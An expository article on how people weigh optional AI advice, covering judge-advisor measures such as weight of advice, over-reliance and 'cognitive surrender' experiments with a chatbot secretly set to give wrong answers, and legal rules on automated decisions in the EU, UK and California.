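# How people weigh AI suggestions that they are free to ignore

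## How the influence of advice is measured

Many AI systems only make suggestions and leave the decision to a person. A judge ruling on bail receives a risk score, a radiologist sees a patch marked on a mammogram, and a saver gets a chatbot's proposal for splitting a pension among funds. These systems can look safer than ones that act on their own because the person may disregard the output, but how much safer they are depends on what people do with the suggestions. People who accept nearly every suggestion offer little protection against a bad system, and those who reject nearly all of them get little benefit from a good one.

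Research on AI suggestions has borrowed most of its methods from earlier psychological studies of how people use advice from other people. Two studies that both report that people "relied on the AI" may have measured quite different things.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard design is the judge-advisor system, which the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described in 1995. The participant, called the "judge" because they make the decision, answers a question alone, sees a piece of advice, and then answers again, free to change the first answer or keep it. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) ran a typical version in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*. Students estimated airline distances between European capitals, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw an earlier participant's estimate, and then gave a final estimate and confidence rating. A control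 group answered everything twice without advice, which let the researchers separate the effect of advice from that of practice.

Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's suggestion shows whether they changed their answer. If a doctor first looks at a scan with the program's verdict already on it and then agrees with the verdict, nobody can tell whether it changed anything. The two-answer method is somewhat artificial, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it harder than people who see the suggestion before forming a view. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 of them used this method.

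Schultze and colleagues list a few stable results from experiments with human advisers. People give more weight to advice when they have signs that it is good. They still give their own opinion too much weight, a habit that psychologists call egocentric discounting. Taking independent, well-meant advice makes their answers more accurate. Egocentric discounting makes AI studies harder to interpret. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people who ignore a program's output may distrust the program, or may just overrate themselves.

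### Weight of advice

For answers that are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first answers 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60, they have moved 20 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first answer, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice completely. With human advisers, the average weight is usually 0.30 to 0.35, according to Logg and colleagues.

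The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. Advice close to the first answer can produce extreme weights. For example, a person who moves from 78 to 84 after advice of 80 gets a weight of 3. Logg and colleagues cut all values off at 0 and 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does the same in one of its summaries, after dropping every round in which the advice was less than five units from the first answer. These choices shift the averages, so small differences in averages between papers mean little.

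Averaging creates a worse problem, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone met the advice halfway or one in which half the people ignored it and the other half copied it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three sets of experiments and found the same pattern in each, with answers clustered at 0 and 1 and the rest spread in between. The people at exactly 0 account for much of the typically low average, which may describe hardly anyone's behaviour.

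Advice may have had an effect even if its weight is 0. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments, which found that people were especially likely to keep their answer when the advice was close to it, but that close advice also made them more confident in that answer. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader object to the field's focus on best guesses on similar grounds, because people can change how certain they are without changing their best guess, and the weight of advice does not measure that change.

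Giving people different advice at random avoids some of these faults. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 employed South Koreans divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their choices. The gap between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the gap between the two portfolios. Changes that people would have made anyway on a second look affect both groups alike and cancel out, so this figure estimates the effect of advice more cleanly than an individual weight does. The individual data show the averaging problem again. About 81% of participants revised, and those who did moved about halfway toward the advice, but counting the rest as zeros lowers the mean weight to roughly 0.4.

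### Whether to respond, and how far to move

The clusters at 0 and 1 suggest that people make two decisions about advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) built a model on that idea. In a set of experiments, more than 1,100 online workers placed paintings in an art period, recognised cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in forum posts or guessed incomes from census data. They answered by setting a slider between two options, and could set it again after seeing advice.

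The first step in the model is activation, meaning whether the person responds to the advice at all. The researchers counted a shift of at least 3.5% of the slider's width as a response. The second step is integration, meaning how far the person then moves. In the four main experiments, workers responded to between 34% and 54.5% of the suggestions, depending on the task and on whether the advice was labeled as coming from AI or a human. The label and people's beliefs about whether AI or humans do better at the task affected how often they responded, but had no clear effect on how far they then moved. People who were more confident in their own first answer responded less often and moved less when they did.

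Vodrahalli and colleagues also tried the design on 37 dermatologists, who had to decide from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They responded to about 30% of the suggestions. More experienced dermatologists responded less often but showed no clear difference in how far they moved the slider when they did, though a modest difference would be easy to miss with so few doctors. The definition of activation is also flawed, because it counts people as unresponsive if they are already certain and the advice supports them, which leaves them no room to move the slider.

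Himmelstein and Budescu used a different approach to reach a similar model, in which a person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and works out a weighted average only when compromising. When they applied the model to data from Logg and colleagues, the extra weight that people gave to algorithms came from the first decision, not the averaging. The results from two models and two data sets therefore agree, and it is reasonable to suspect that an intervention that "raises the weight of advice" often just persuades more people to take any notice of it.

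### How much weight would be right

None of this shows whether people follow advice too much or too little. For that one needs a benchmark, and for numerical estimates there is a simple one, which Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive. It assumes that the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent and that neither party leans systematically high or low. Let *p* be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and *a* the spread of the adviser's. If the final answer puts weight *w* on the advice, the variance of its error is

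(1 − w)² × p² + w² × a²

and this is smallest when

w = (1/a²) / (1/a² + 1/p²)

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its error variance. The best weight to give advice is its precision divided by the sum of its precision and the precision of the person's own estimate.

If an AI's estimates have an error spread of 10 and a person's have a spread of 20, the precisions are 1/100 and 1/400, and the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.8. At that weight the final answers have a spread of about 8.9, which is better than either achieves alone. A person who weights the two equally, at 0.5, ends up with a spread of about 11.2, which is worse than copying the AI. At a weight of 0.3, which is ordinary for human advice, the spread is 14.3.

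Following good advice is rational, so a large influence is not in itself a mistake. Judging whether people moved too far requires knowing how accurate both they and the advice were. Logg and colleagues had a benchmark for this in one experiment, where they told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. An average of that many independent guesses is about 314 times as precise as one guess, so the best weight to give it was very close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34.

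People may give advice too little weight because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves, and both errors lower the weight in the same way. In the example above, a person who overestimates their own precision threefold, relative to the AI's, would choose a weight of 0.57 and think it optimal. In work on fact-checking with AI help, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute the underweighting more to overconfidence in one's own information than to doubts about the AI.

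The benchmark is valid only if its assumptions hold. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the person's first answer adds less information to the AI's advice. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight on the advice from 0.8 to 1. If both err in the same direction on average, no weighting removes the shared bias.

The right weight also varies from case to case, because people sometimes know things that the system does not. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm the same weight throughout, so they followed it too closely when they had useful private information and not closely enough when they did not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to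 61%. A participant's average weight could therefore seem reasonable even if the weight was wrong for almost every product.

### Yes-or-no choices

Many decisions, such as whether to do a biopsy or detain someone, have only two options, so researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice. Instead, they count switches, where a person changes their answer after seeing the advice, or how often final answers match the advice. Neither count reflects whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

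| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switch to bad advice: over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switch to good advice: justified reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Good advice rejected: under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement from the start: influence unknown |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake: over-reliance in some studies only |

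Researchers disagree about whether to count a case as over-reliance when the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes these cases because the person may not have relied on the AI at all. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the studies they reviewed, counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. Suppose that an AI is wrong in 100 cases, that the person had already made the same mistake in 40 of them and keeps that answer, and that the person switches from right to wrong in 15 of the other 60. The older convention gives an over-reliance rate of 55% (55 of 100), and the stricter one gives 25% (15 of 60). The stricter rate isolates the effect of the advice, but the older one is arguably more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often bad suggestions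 end up as final decisions.

Whichever count a study uses, it needs to cover both kinds of error: rejecting right advice and following wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a test of a display that broke the AI's advice down by type of input. With the display, people followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, against 69.8% without it) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The display had made people more accepting of advice in general and no better at telling good advice from bad.

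*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates general willingness to accept advice from discernment using signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well people tell a signal from noise. Following right advice is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. General willingness to accept raises both rates, while only discernment raises hits relative to false alarms. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. If the person always follows the AI, the final decisions are right 80% of the time, compared with 70% if the person ignores it, even though accepting every wrong suggestion gives the person the worst possible over-reliance rate. If, when the two disagree, the person instead accepts 70% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, accuracy is about 83%.

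### Names for the biases, and the trouble with asking about trust

Automation bias, the oldest of three common terms in this literature, is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits.

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, but complaints that experts distrust formulas go back at least to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. Logg and colleagues coined the term algorithm appreciation for giving such advice more weight. They also point out that later writers have applied the 2015 result too broadly. Participants in that study turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes,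 but before that they preferred it or were indifferent.

Aversion and appreciation describe how people treat an algorithm compared with a human adviser, while over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the advice was right. Aversion is therefore different from under-reliance. The participants who gave an algorithm a weight of 0.34 when it deserved nearly 1 still gave it more weight than they gave another person, so they showed appreciation even though they under-relied on the advice. Automation bias means over-relying because of too little checking. Someone who checks a wrong suggestion carefully and accepts it anyway has over-relied for some other reason.

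Many studies ask people whether they trust the system, which is much easier than observing what they do but measures an attitude rather than reliance itself. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may rely on a system without trusting it much, because they have to, or may trust it mainly because it agrees with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to depend on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

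Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for right or wrong answers, and then rate it. Participants' ratings mostly matched their behaviour. In one experiment, however, where some participants never learned the correct answers, the assistant's record affected how deceptive they rated it but not how often they followed it in the final trial. They followed the assistant 48% of the time if it had been wrong in every earlier trial and 38% of the time if it had always been right, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

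## What it means for a suggestion to be optional

Participants in advice experiments can ignore the advice without having to justify it. Companies and public bodies also describe many of their AI tools as optional or as "decision support", but people who use such tools at work often have less freedom than the participants. The word "optional" has at least four different meanings here, and a tool can be optional in one sense but not in the others.

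A suggestion is optional to consult if the person can choose whether to see it. It is optional to follow if the person may decide otherwise after seeing it. It can be refused without penalty if deciding otherwise brings no extra work, no demand for an explanation and no added blame when things go badly. It has no effect on a person who refuses it if they believe and do exactly what they would have without seeing it.

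Anyone can check the software and the rules for its use to see whether people must consult a suggestion or follow it. The negative consequences of refusing are harder to see, since they often come from managers or colleagues. People who refuse a suggestion can't easily tell whether it affected them, because they don't know what they would have thought without it. To measure the effect, researchers need a comparison group that never saw the suggestion. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt found that even people who keep their first answer may become more confident in it after seeing a suggestion.

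### Four hard cases

| Suggestion | Optional to consult? | Optional to follow? | Refusable at no cost? | Without effect if refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a side window | Yes, until the person reads its answer | Yes | Usually | Certain only if the person never opens it |
| AI summary above search results | Barely | Yes | Nearly (some scrolling) | Uncertain |
| Autocomplete phrase | No, while the feature is on | Yes | Nearly (more typing) | Uncertain |
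| Risk score that a judge must read | No | Yes | Depends on the court | Uncertain |

The chatbot comes closest to being optional in every sense, because it suggests nothing until the user types a question. But once users have read the answer, they can no longer choose not to consult it. A workplace can also take that choice away without changing the software, for instance by tracking how often employees use the tool.

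People see the AI summary above search results before they can decide whether to skip it, and by then they have probably read a line or two. An autocomplete phrase appears even earlier, while the writer is still working out what to say. Judge-advisor experiments depend on a first answer that the participant gives alone, but a writer using autocomplete may not have formed one. If the writer accepts the phrase, neither they nor a researcher can easily tell whether it replaced a different thought or saved them from typing what they already had in mind.

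The risk score is the only one of the four that the person has a duty to look at. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes such a system in Kentucky, where from June 2011 a court officer had to tell the judge each defendant's risk level over the phone. State law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". Judges therefore had to consult the score but were free to reject the recommendation, and the formal requirement for doing so took only a few seconds to meet.

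Informal obstacles to overriding a suggestion can be much greater. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support each received. Advisers could formally override the category. According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article that draws on a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the advisers had heavy caseloads, little training and no guidance on when an override was justified. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they attracted attention from higher up. The Polish advisers had about as much freedom on paper as the Kentucky judges, but using it could get them in trouble with a manager.

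### From prediction to binding rule

Systems also differ in how much direction they give. Albright arranges them in a range with four steps:

1. The person decides with no information from an algorithm.
2. The person sees a prediction, such as a level of risk.
3. The person sees a prediction and a recommendation about what to do.
4. A rule based on the algorithm settles the outcome.

A recommendation contains a value judgment that a prediction does not, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Kentucky's tool added up points for things like earlier failures to appear in court. A total of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The legislature had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and it chose to recommend that people with 13 points or fewer go home without paying. With the same predictions, it could have recommended this only for people with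 5 points or fewer, or for everyone.

How free people are to ignore an algorithm also matters when reading the research, because a finding about one arrangement may not apply to another. Studies that find algorithms outperforming people usually compare unaided human judgment with a binding rule. Most real systems fall between these extremes, and Albright points out that studies of such systems often group predictions and recommendations together as "the algorithm".

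How much a suggestion directs people can vary separately from how free they are to ignore it. For example, a court can require judges to read a prediction that comes with no recommendation, while people can choose whether to open a chatbot that readily gives them instructions. A prediction can also work much like a binding rule if the people who receive it nearly always act on it in the same way.

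### The argument that the person still decides

Defenders of advisory systems often rely, openly or not, on an argument with four premises:

1. People who receive a suggestion keep a view of their own.
2. They weigh the suggestion by its quality.
3. A suggestion that they reject leaves no trace.
4. Refusing a suggestion costs nothing.

It follows, on this argument, that the decision stays with the person, and so does the responsibility for it.

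Each premise rules out a different way in which a system could end up making the decision. A person with no view of their own has nothing to compare the suggestion with and can only accept or reject it. If a person has a view but gives way to good and bad suggestions alike, the result depends on what the system suggests. If rejected suggestions still shift what people think, refusing one does not restore the decision they would have made alone. And if refusing causes trouble, a person's agreement is poor evidence that they were persuaded, since they may have agreed to avoid that trouble.

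Even if all four premises are true, concluding that the decider is responsible requires a moral assumption, roughly that people are responsible for a decision if they understood it and could freely have made another. Most people would accept that, but it doesn't make the decider solely responsible. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous dose and a pharmacist who could have refused dispenses it, both have done something wrong. A false premise doesn't automatically excuse anyone either. A radiologist who copies a program's conclusion because she is in a hurry hasn't weighed it by its quality, and her patient may reasonably blame her more for that. So evidence that suggestions sway people counts against the claim that the decision is wholly theirs, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the result.

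The argument is most convincing if one treats its premises as matters of degree. Nobody weighs advice perfectly. A judge without a risk score still hears from a prosecutor, and a saver without a chatbot may ask a relative. Few people conclude that such a judge or saver hasn't made their own decision. Defenders of advisory AI can fairly ask why a program's moderate influence should count for more than a person's.

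One argument for offering optional AI advice is respect for choice. An adult who asks a chatbot how to divide a pension is entitled to get an answer and to use it badly, and it would be condescending to withhold useful advice because the person might give it too much weight. This argument is strongest when the person deciding bears the consequences. It is weaker when a judge or a bank uses a score, because the defendant or loan applicant didn't ask for it and can't choose to ignore it.

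The other main support is the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decider never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before choosing. Let *u(a)* be the value of taking action *a*, and let *s* be the signal that the decider might see. Then

average over *s* of [max over *a* of E(*u(a)* | *s*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u(a)*)

A decider who sees the signal and then chooses the best action can expect to do at least as well as if they had chosen blind, because they could always ignore the signal and take the action they would have chosen without it.

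Suppose a bank earns €100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €500 on each default, and that 80% of applicants would repay. Lending to everyone loses €20 per applicant on average, so without more information the bank does best to refuse them all and earn nothing. A credit score then splits the applicants into two equal groups, with repayment rates of 95% and 65%. Lending only to the better group earns an average of €70 per loan, or €35 per applicant. If the score is worthless and both groups repay at 80%, a bank that knows this ignores the score and is no worse off.

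Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting a predictive algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no rise in crime. The estimate compares human judgment with a binding rule, so it shows how much useful information the predictions contain, but not how judges would use that information if they were free to ignore it.

Good's theorem applies only to people who know how reliable the signal is. A bank that mistakes the worthless score for the good one lends to half its applicants and loses an average of €10 per applicant, when it would have lost nothing without a score. The claim that an optional suggestion can do no harm therefore depends on people weighing suggestions by their quality. The theorem also assumes that a suggestion changes only what a person knows, but Albright's results from Kentucky are consistent with recommendations also changing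 the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

### When a score is itself the decision

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The agency gave her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

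The dispute was over Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. SCHUFA said that it made no decision. If a bank employee looked at the score before refusing a loan, the bank could say that its decision was not solely automated.

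The EU's Court of Justice rejected that account in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. The judges held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate someone. They also found that the score affected the woman significantly, because the German court that referred the case had established that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was poor. When a score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing it is already an automated decision, and EU law prohibits it unless an exception applies.

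The judges worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. The right to an explanation can matter even when little money is at stake. Recent-ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case on the same provisions, which began when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

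In the SCHUFA ruling, the judges considered what recipients of a score normally do rather than what they are allowed to do. The banks were free to lend to people with poor scores but hardly ever did, so the judges treated the score itself as a decision. They didn't say how often recipients must follow a score before its role becomes "determining", and they took the facts about the banks from the referring court. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) found it not entirely clear that a score can count as a decision at all.

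A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk of repeated domestic violence, and People Managing People reports that an outside audit found officers accepted its scores in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that this might reflect justified trust, but questioned how much independent judgment was left. The difference between these explanations is crucial to someone studying reliance, but it mattered less to the applicant in the SCHUFA case. Even if a bank refused nearly everyone with a poor score because it had checked that the scores were accurate, she would still need to know how the agency had arrived at hers.

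Article 22 still applied in its original form in December 2026, but it may change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, reads the proposal as moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to remove that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only once its members have also agreed a position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

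### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead tries to make sure that the people overseeing a system can do so properly. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the wording as of July 2026, providers must supply such a system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override it or decline to use it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons".

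Lawmakers therefore did not assume that people weigh suggestions by their quality, but the remedy they chose is fairly weak. People can be aware of a bias and still have it, and a provider can help overseers stay aware without showing that they catch any more errors. Article 14 covers the freedom not to consult a system and the freedom not to follow it, but it does not address the negative consequences of refusing. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary authority, which the Polish advisers had, and the necessary support, which they lacked.

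Adding a human does not normally take a system out of the high-risk class. The Act does contain an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the words that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes. To qualify, the system must do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
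- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement may help to show that a system's task is limited in one of these ways, but a provider can't escape the rules "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. Providers cannot use the exemption for systems that profile people, which appears to exclude the typical bail or credit score, even if it is only advisory, because such a score evaluates a particular person.

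The draft also covers attempts to split a system into parts that look harmless. If several components together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would classify them as one system. The SCHUFA case raised a similar concern, because the agency and the bank could each have attributed the decision to the other.

Chatbots raise another problem because a general-purpose assistant can help with a poem or a hiring decision. Under the draft, a provider that presents such a system as suitable for almost anything, and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service will not be enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. The European Commission adds that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

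In December 2026, Article 14 was part of EU law, but a company selling a hiring tool did not yet have to comply with it. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain and California

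The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. At a minimum, an employee who confirms every result without looking is not meaningfully involved. The Act also lets organisations make solely automated decisions more freely, subject to safeguards, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records.

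California's privacy regulator has adopted a more detailed test of human involvement for businesses that use automated tools in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is easier to apply than the British wording, and it would exclude an overworked clerk who sees only a score. Unlike the Court of Justice's ruling in the SCHUFA case, the test does not depend on how often people follow the output. A reviewer who reads every file carefully and has the authority to reject any recommendation would pass, even if they had never rejected one.

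## What people do when consulting the AI is up to them

The argument that the person still decides rests on the premise that people keep a view of their own when they receive a suggestion. Judge-advisor experiments are poorly suited to testing this premise because they make participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice. A more revealing test lets people open a chatbot whenever they like, including before they have thought about the question, and leaves them free to ignore its suggestions.

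### An optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

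Each question came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use as much or as little as they wanted before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could did so on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

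The 80% figure covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. Those who distrusted it or felt sure of the answer could choose not to consult it. Across all the questions on which the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it and adopted its answer about 42% of the time. Some of them would have said 10 cents anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own. Nobody can identify these people without an initial answer to compare with their final one.

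The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. Accuracy fell by 14 points across all questions. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did. In that case, wrong advice replaced a right answer roughly a quarter of the times people consulted the chatbot. That is much less than 80%, but still a large effect for a tool that everyone could ignore.

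The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who did not, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

People may ask for help even more often when a task takes some work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 Americans write plans for four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. They told participants there was "no requirement to look at and/or use" the AI's plan, but participants asked for it on 81% of the tasks. Only 16 people never asked. Of the plans people wrote after asking, 53% were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 5% of the plans by people who declined.

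The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in 30% of the plans written without the AI's help and only 15% of those written with it. But the plans written with help were about twice as complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer compared with 27%. Participants chose whether to ask for help, and those who were less confident in their own planning asked more often, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result suggests that people can lose their own view in a way that accuracy on puzzles doesn't measure, because a mostly complete plan gives them little reason to look for what is missing.

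### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for the behaviour they observed, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, an older term for giving a tool a limited task as part of one's own reasoning.

Someone adding up a restaurant bill on a calculator decides which numbers to add and what to do with the total, and would probably notice if it came to €9,000. A person who copies a chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle also hands over the work of deciding what kind of problem it is. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for mathematics, uses this distinction to explain why students retained less after using generative AI, although calculators had not caused a similar decline.

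Shaw and Nave used people's answers to infer how carefully they had thought. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted giving its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and getting the question right as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

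This method doesn't distinguish a person who studied the explanation and found it convincing from one who copied the answer without reading it. It also leaves out cases where the chatbot was right, although people can copy a right answer just as thoughtlessly. The experiments are therefore good evidence of over-reliance, but weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking.

Differences between participants give the idea some support. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did better on a short intelligence test, were less affected by wrong advice, while those who trusted AI more were more affected. But people who are good at puzzles are also better at spotting a bad explanation, so these results don't show how much thought the others gave the advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also didn't test whether a chatbot's humanlike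 manner encourages surrender.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

If people copy the chatbot to save effort, they should copy it more when they are in a hurry and less when they have a reason to be careful. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested hurry by giving about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. These participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (49.9% of the time against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%).

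Time pressure mainly made people worse at finding the right answer. Unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because the researchers counted running out of time as a mistake. People also became less able to correct the chatbot. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of the cases where they consulted the chatbot.

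The third experiment produced a clearer change. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after every question whether they were right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice.

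The experiment combined the money and the feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. The feedback may have accounted for much of the effect, since it let participants discover within a few minutes that the chatbot was often wrong. People who ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a pension seldom find out so quickly. Even with both the money and the feedback, when participants asked for the chatbot's answer and it was wrong, they followed it 58% of the time.

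The improvement looks smaller when compared with how participants did unaided. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot, and 64.2% of those with money and feedback got it right, compared with 42.4% of the others. When the chatbot was available but wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%, about 19 and 12 points lower. One unaided question per person is weak evidence for comparing the two drops, but it does suggest that motivation improved people's own reasoning without protecting it much from bad advice.

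### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person's own view can also be that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

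The researchers picked details they expected to be rare in online text, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. In many studies of reliance, people may benefit from following the AI because it performs well. This design removes that ambiguity, since people don't benefit from following advice that is nearly always wrong.

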